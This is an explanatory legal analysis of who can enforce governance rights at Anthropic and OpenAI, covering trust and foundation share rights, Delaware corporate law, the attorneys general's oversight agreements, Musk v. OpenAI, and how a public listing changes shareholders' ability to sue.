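| Right | Who can sue if the company ignores it | Who can sue if the holder neglects it |
|---|---|---|
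| Anthropic's Class T share | The trustees | The company and some long-standing shareholders |
| OpenAI's Class N share | The foundation | The attorneys general of California and Delaware |
| The OpenAI safety committee's approval right | The foundation, under its contract with OpenAI Group | The same attorneys general |
| An investor's protective provision | The investors in that class | Nobody |
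| The US government's share in US Steel | The government | Probably nobody |

### The holder's own suit

Disputes over appointment rights are the easiest to settle. Section 225 of the Delaware General Corporation Law lets any shareholder or director ask the Court of Chancery to decide who the directors are. If Anthropic's trustees elected a director and the rest of the board refused to seat her, the trustees could sue to have her seated, and so could an employee with one share.

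Timing matters more for a veto over a transaction. Before the deal closes, the holder can ask for an injunction, a court order forbidding the company to go ahead. The holder has to show that it will probably win, that it would otherwise suffer harm money can't repair, and that this harm outweighs the harm an injunction would do. Irreparable harm should be easier for a purpose trust to prove than for an investor, because the trust has no financial loss that money could compensate.

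Once a deal has closed, the holder of a veto may get only money. In the *ION Geophysical* dispute, the investor could not get the company's notes cancelled. The court instead awarded it $300,000 in 2013, a small fraction of what it wanted. The sum was an estimate of what the investor could have charged for its consent. That measure suits a holder who would have sold its consent, but it is of little use to a trust that would have refused at any price.

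Delay is especially harmful when the asset is a model. A court can order a buyer to return the weights and delete its copies, but by then the buyer may have used the weights to train another model.

### Void acts and late objections

A holder who waits too long can lose the right to challenge a voidable act, as in *Moelis*, but not a void one. A company can also defend a voidable act by showing that the holder behaved as if it had accepted the act.

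The wording of a veto can determine whether it is still enforceable after its holder acquiesces in a breach. In *XRI v. Holifield* (2022), an owner of a limited liability company transferred his units in breach of its operating agreement, which said that such transfers were void. The trial judge found that the company had acquiesced in the transfer, but the Delaware Supreme Court held that the transfer was void anyway because the parties had agreed to that result.

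Delaware also lets companies repair some void acts. Under sections 204 and 205 of the code, a company can ratify an act that it failed to authorise properly, and the Court of Chancery can validate one. A company that has overridden a veto might try to use either procedure.

View, a glassmaker, closed a financing after its founder had withdrawn his consent. An arbitrator sided with the founder, which threw doubt on that round and the later ones built on it, roughly $500 million in all. View then ratified the financings under section 204. In *Nguyen v. View* (2017), the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the founder's challenge, reasoning that the procedure exists to correct mistakes and that he had deliberately withheld consent. The legislature amended section 204 the next year but left the court free to reject a ratification in such cases.

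A trust that refuses consent should therefore do so in writing. If it does not reply, the company still lacks the consent it needs, but can more easily present its failure to get that consent as an oversight.

### Shareholder suits over the public benefit

Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can sue directors who breach their balancing duty, but section 367 of the Delaware Code requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2 per cent of the outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2 per cent.

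A 2 per cent stake in an unlisted company worth $1 trillion costs $20 billion. At OpenAI Group's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the same stake costs about $17 billion. The foundation and Microsoft can meet that minimum, but hardly any employee could. If the trillion-dollar company were listed, the minimum would fall to $2 million, or 0.0002 per cent of its value.

Anthropic is already listed. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that The Standard reported before the listing, 2 per cent of the company was worth $30 billion. Its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, sold 564,000 shares at about $90 each on 27 November 2026, according to his *SEC Form 4* (2026). At that price, $2 million buys about 22,200 shares.

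The plaintiffs keep the $2 million in shares, but they risk a fall in the price and have to pay their lawyers. They also generally can't buy in after a bad decision and then sue, because a derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, generally requires the plaintiff to have owned shares when the directors acted.

The trust itself appears to fall short of the threshold for suing over the balancing duty, because its Class T share has no economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). To bring such a suit, the trustees would need to join with ordinary shareholders. They can sue on their own to defend their right to elect directors, because that suit doesn't enforce the balancing duty.

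Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter opposing OpenAI's original restructuring plan, argued that suits of this kind would push a company towards profit, because only shareholders can bring them and most want higher returns. The argument is strong for an unlisted company, where a plaintiff needs a stake worth billions, but weaker after a listing, when a few employees worried about safety could pool their shares and sue to make the company give it more weight.

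Shareholders who sued would still probably lose. Under section 365, directors satisfy their duty if they are informed and have no conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve the decision. A board that read the safety reports and released the model anyway would usually meet that test. OpenAI Group's certificate sets a stricter rule on safety and security by forbidding directors to consider shareholders' profits. A shareholder could argue that section 367 doesn't apply to a suit over that rule, because the rule leaves directors nothing to balance.

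### A trust with no beneficiary to complain

Anthropic's trust has no beneficiaries who could sue the trustees for neglecting their duties. If it were a charity, an attorney general could step in, but Morley and colleagues describe it as a purpose trust under section 3556 of Delaware's trust law, which covers noncharitable purposes.

That leaves Anthropic and its long-standing shareholders, who can sue under the Trust Agreement. The shareholders must have held a minimum percentage of the equity for a minimum time, but the lawyers' 2023 account gives neither figure. The trust also has an administrative trustee, a Delaware institution with narrow powers, to keep disputes under Delaware law and in Delaware courts.

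Both kinds of plaintiff own or run the business that the trustees are supposed to watch. Investors would have a reason to sue if the trustees elected directors who halted a profitable model, and they could point out that the trust's purpose includes pursuing profit as well as the mission. But they would have little reason to complain if the trustees never objected to anything. Neither someone harmed by a model nor an employee without enough stock could enforce the trust.

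Anthropic could correct this by naming an enforcer with no stake in the company, such as a university or a retired judge, who could ask the court to remove trustees for neglect. An outsider with that power might bring weak cases or seek publicity, so the agreement would have to limit the grounds for a suit.

### What the attorneys general can demand

OpenAI's foundation is a charity, so public officials can enforce its purpose. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and the Delaware Department of Justice says OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". She obtained a promise of advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, though the announcement doesn't specify how many days.

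The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the foundation's 21-day notice of a change of control to include all the material facts, and the 21 days don't begin until it does. The attorney general can ask for more information and hire experts at the foundation's expense. Members of the foundation's strategy committee must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior people from OpenAI Group must be available every quarter.

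He also receives the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right, and any important amendment to it, so California can check terms that the public cannot read.

If the foundation violated the memorandum, California could sue it in San Francisco Superior Court. The memorandum gives nobody else a right to sue. It also sets no penalty, so a judge would have to choose the remedy, most likely an order to comply. OpenAI Group isn't a party to the memorandum, so the foundation would have to use its control over the company to comply.

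These duties have no end date. The memorandum lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it, although some of its terms apply only while the foundation holds Class N. The Delaware announcement doesn't give one either. California's attorney general kept all his other legal rights, and state law gives him ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust.

OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general will last only as long as both sides remain committed to it. One expert interviewed by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because its structure was lowering the share price in a public listing. Both attorney general offices were on the ballot in November 2026, and a new attorney general could give OpenAI less attention.

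In its September review, Not For Private Gain (2026) urges the attorneys general to watch OpenAI's compliance, but the main assessment mentions no enforcement action by either. This omission is weak evidence of neglect, because the meetings are private and the attorneys general can get results without suing.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, as a donor, tried to enforce OpenAI's mission. He gave it $38 million in its early years, and in 2024 he sued the organisation, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its president. In 2026 a jury heard three claims: that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, that the defendants had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had aided the breach.

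Musk asked the court to make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the restructuring (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). A win would have given him, a private donor, more influence over OpenAI's structure than either attorney general had used.

After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-person advisory jury deliberated for less than two hours and found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims, as CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports.

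Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates for these claims as August 2021 and August 2022, and for the third claim as November 2021. The first two dates are three and two years before August 2024, when Musk filed in federal court after dropping an earlier state case. Musk said he understood the change at OpenAI only in 2023, but the jury found that he had known of the conduct as early as 2021.

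The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Two law professors testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm, partly because of the value it had created for the nonprofit, but the jury didn't have to decide whether they were right.

The case also does little to settle who may defend a nonprofit's mission. A donor usually can't sue over a completed gift, because the attorney general represents the public. Musk argued that he had given the money for a specific charitable purpose, which OpenAI then had to honour. OpenAI replied that his donations came with no commitment to remain a nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers let the claim go to trial, so she did not rule out a donor's suit at the outset. But the judgment was based on when Musk sued, so it gives later donors little to rely on.

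Such a donor might object only to the October 2025 recapitalization. If that counted as a new breach, the three-year limit would run until October 2028. The donor would still have to prove standing and explain why a court should undo a deal that two attorneys general chose not to oppose.

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His company xAI has also appealed to that court in a separate case, in which it accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

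### What a public listing adds

On 7 October 2026, loops wrote that Anthropic's Trust Agreement was still secret and that the trust had no duty to publish anything about itself. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements with its prospectus. They were among 33 exhibits that Rijo (2026) describes in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Shareholders can now read the terms before deciding whether to sue.

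The exhibits also show that two charities that own Anthropic shares have given Dario Amodei irrevocable authority to vote those shares. A charity might still be able to sue over the public benefit if its shares were worth $2 million, because the right to sue under section 367 depends on owning shares, not voting them. The exhibits also show that employees lose their Class E voting stock if they join a competitor, so a researcher who left for a rival over safety concerns would lose that vote.

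Securities rules let a company redact contract terms that are immaterial and that it treats as confidential, and Anthropic withheld many prices and revenue targets from its commercial contracts. OpenAI's draft prospectus is still confidential. If OpenAI Group goes public, it will have to publish its material contracts, which will probably include its contract with the foundation's safety committee.

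A stock market listing also brings in investors who can sue for their losses if the prospectus misdescribes a veto. This gives the company a reason to describe the veto accurately, but it doesn't let investors force the holder to use it.

Because OpenAI's two boards overlap, the foundation would probably find it as hard to sue OpenAI Group as to replace its directors. Anthropic's trustees don't have that conflict, but they may need the company's money. Morley and colleagues explain that the trustees can request any resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, and that Anthropic can refuse a request whose cost is clearly unreasonable and far exceeds the benefit. If the trustees wanted to sue Anthropic, they might have to ask it to pay their lawyers. A legal fund set up before any dispute, under the trustees' sole control, would avoid that.
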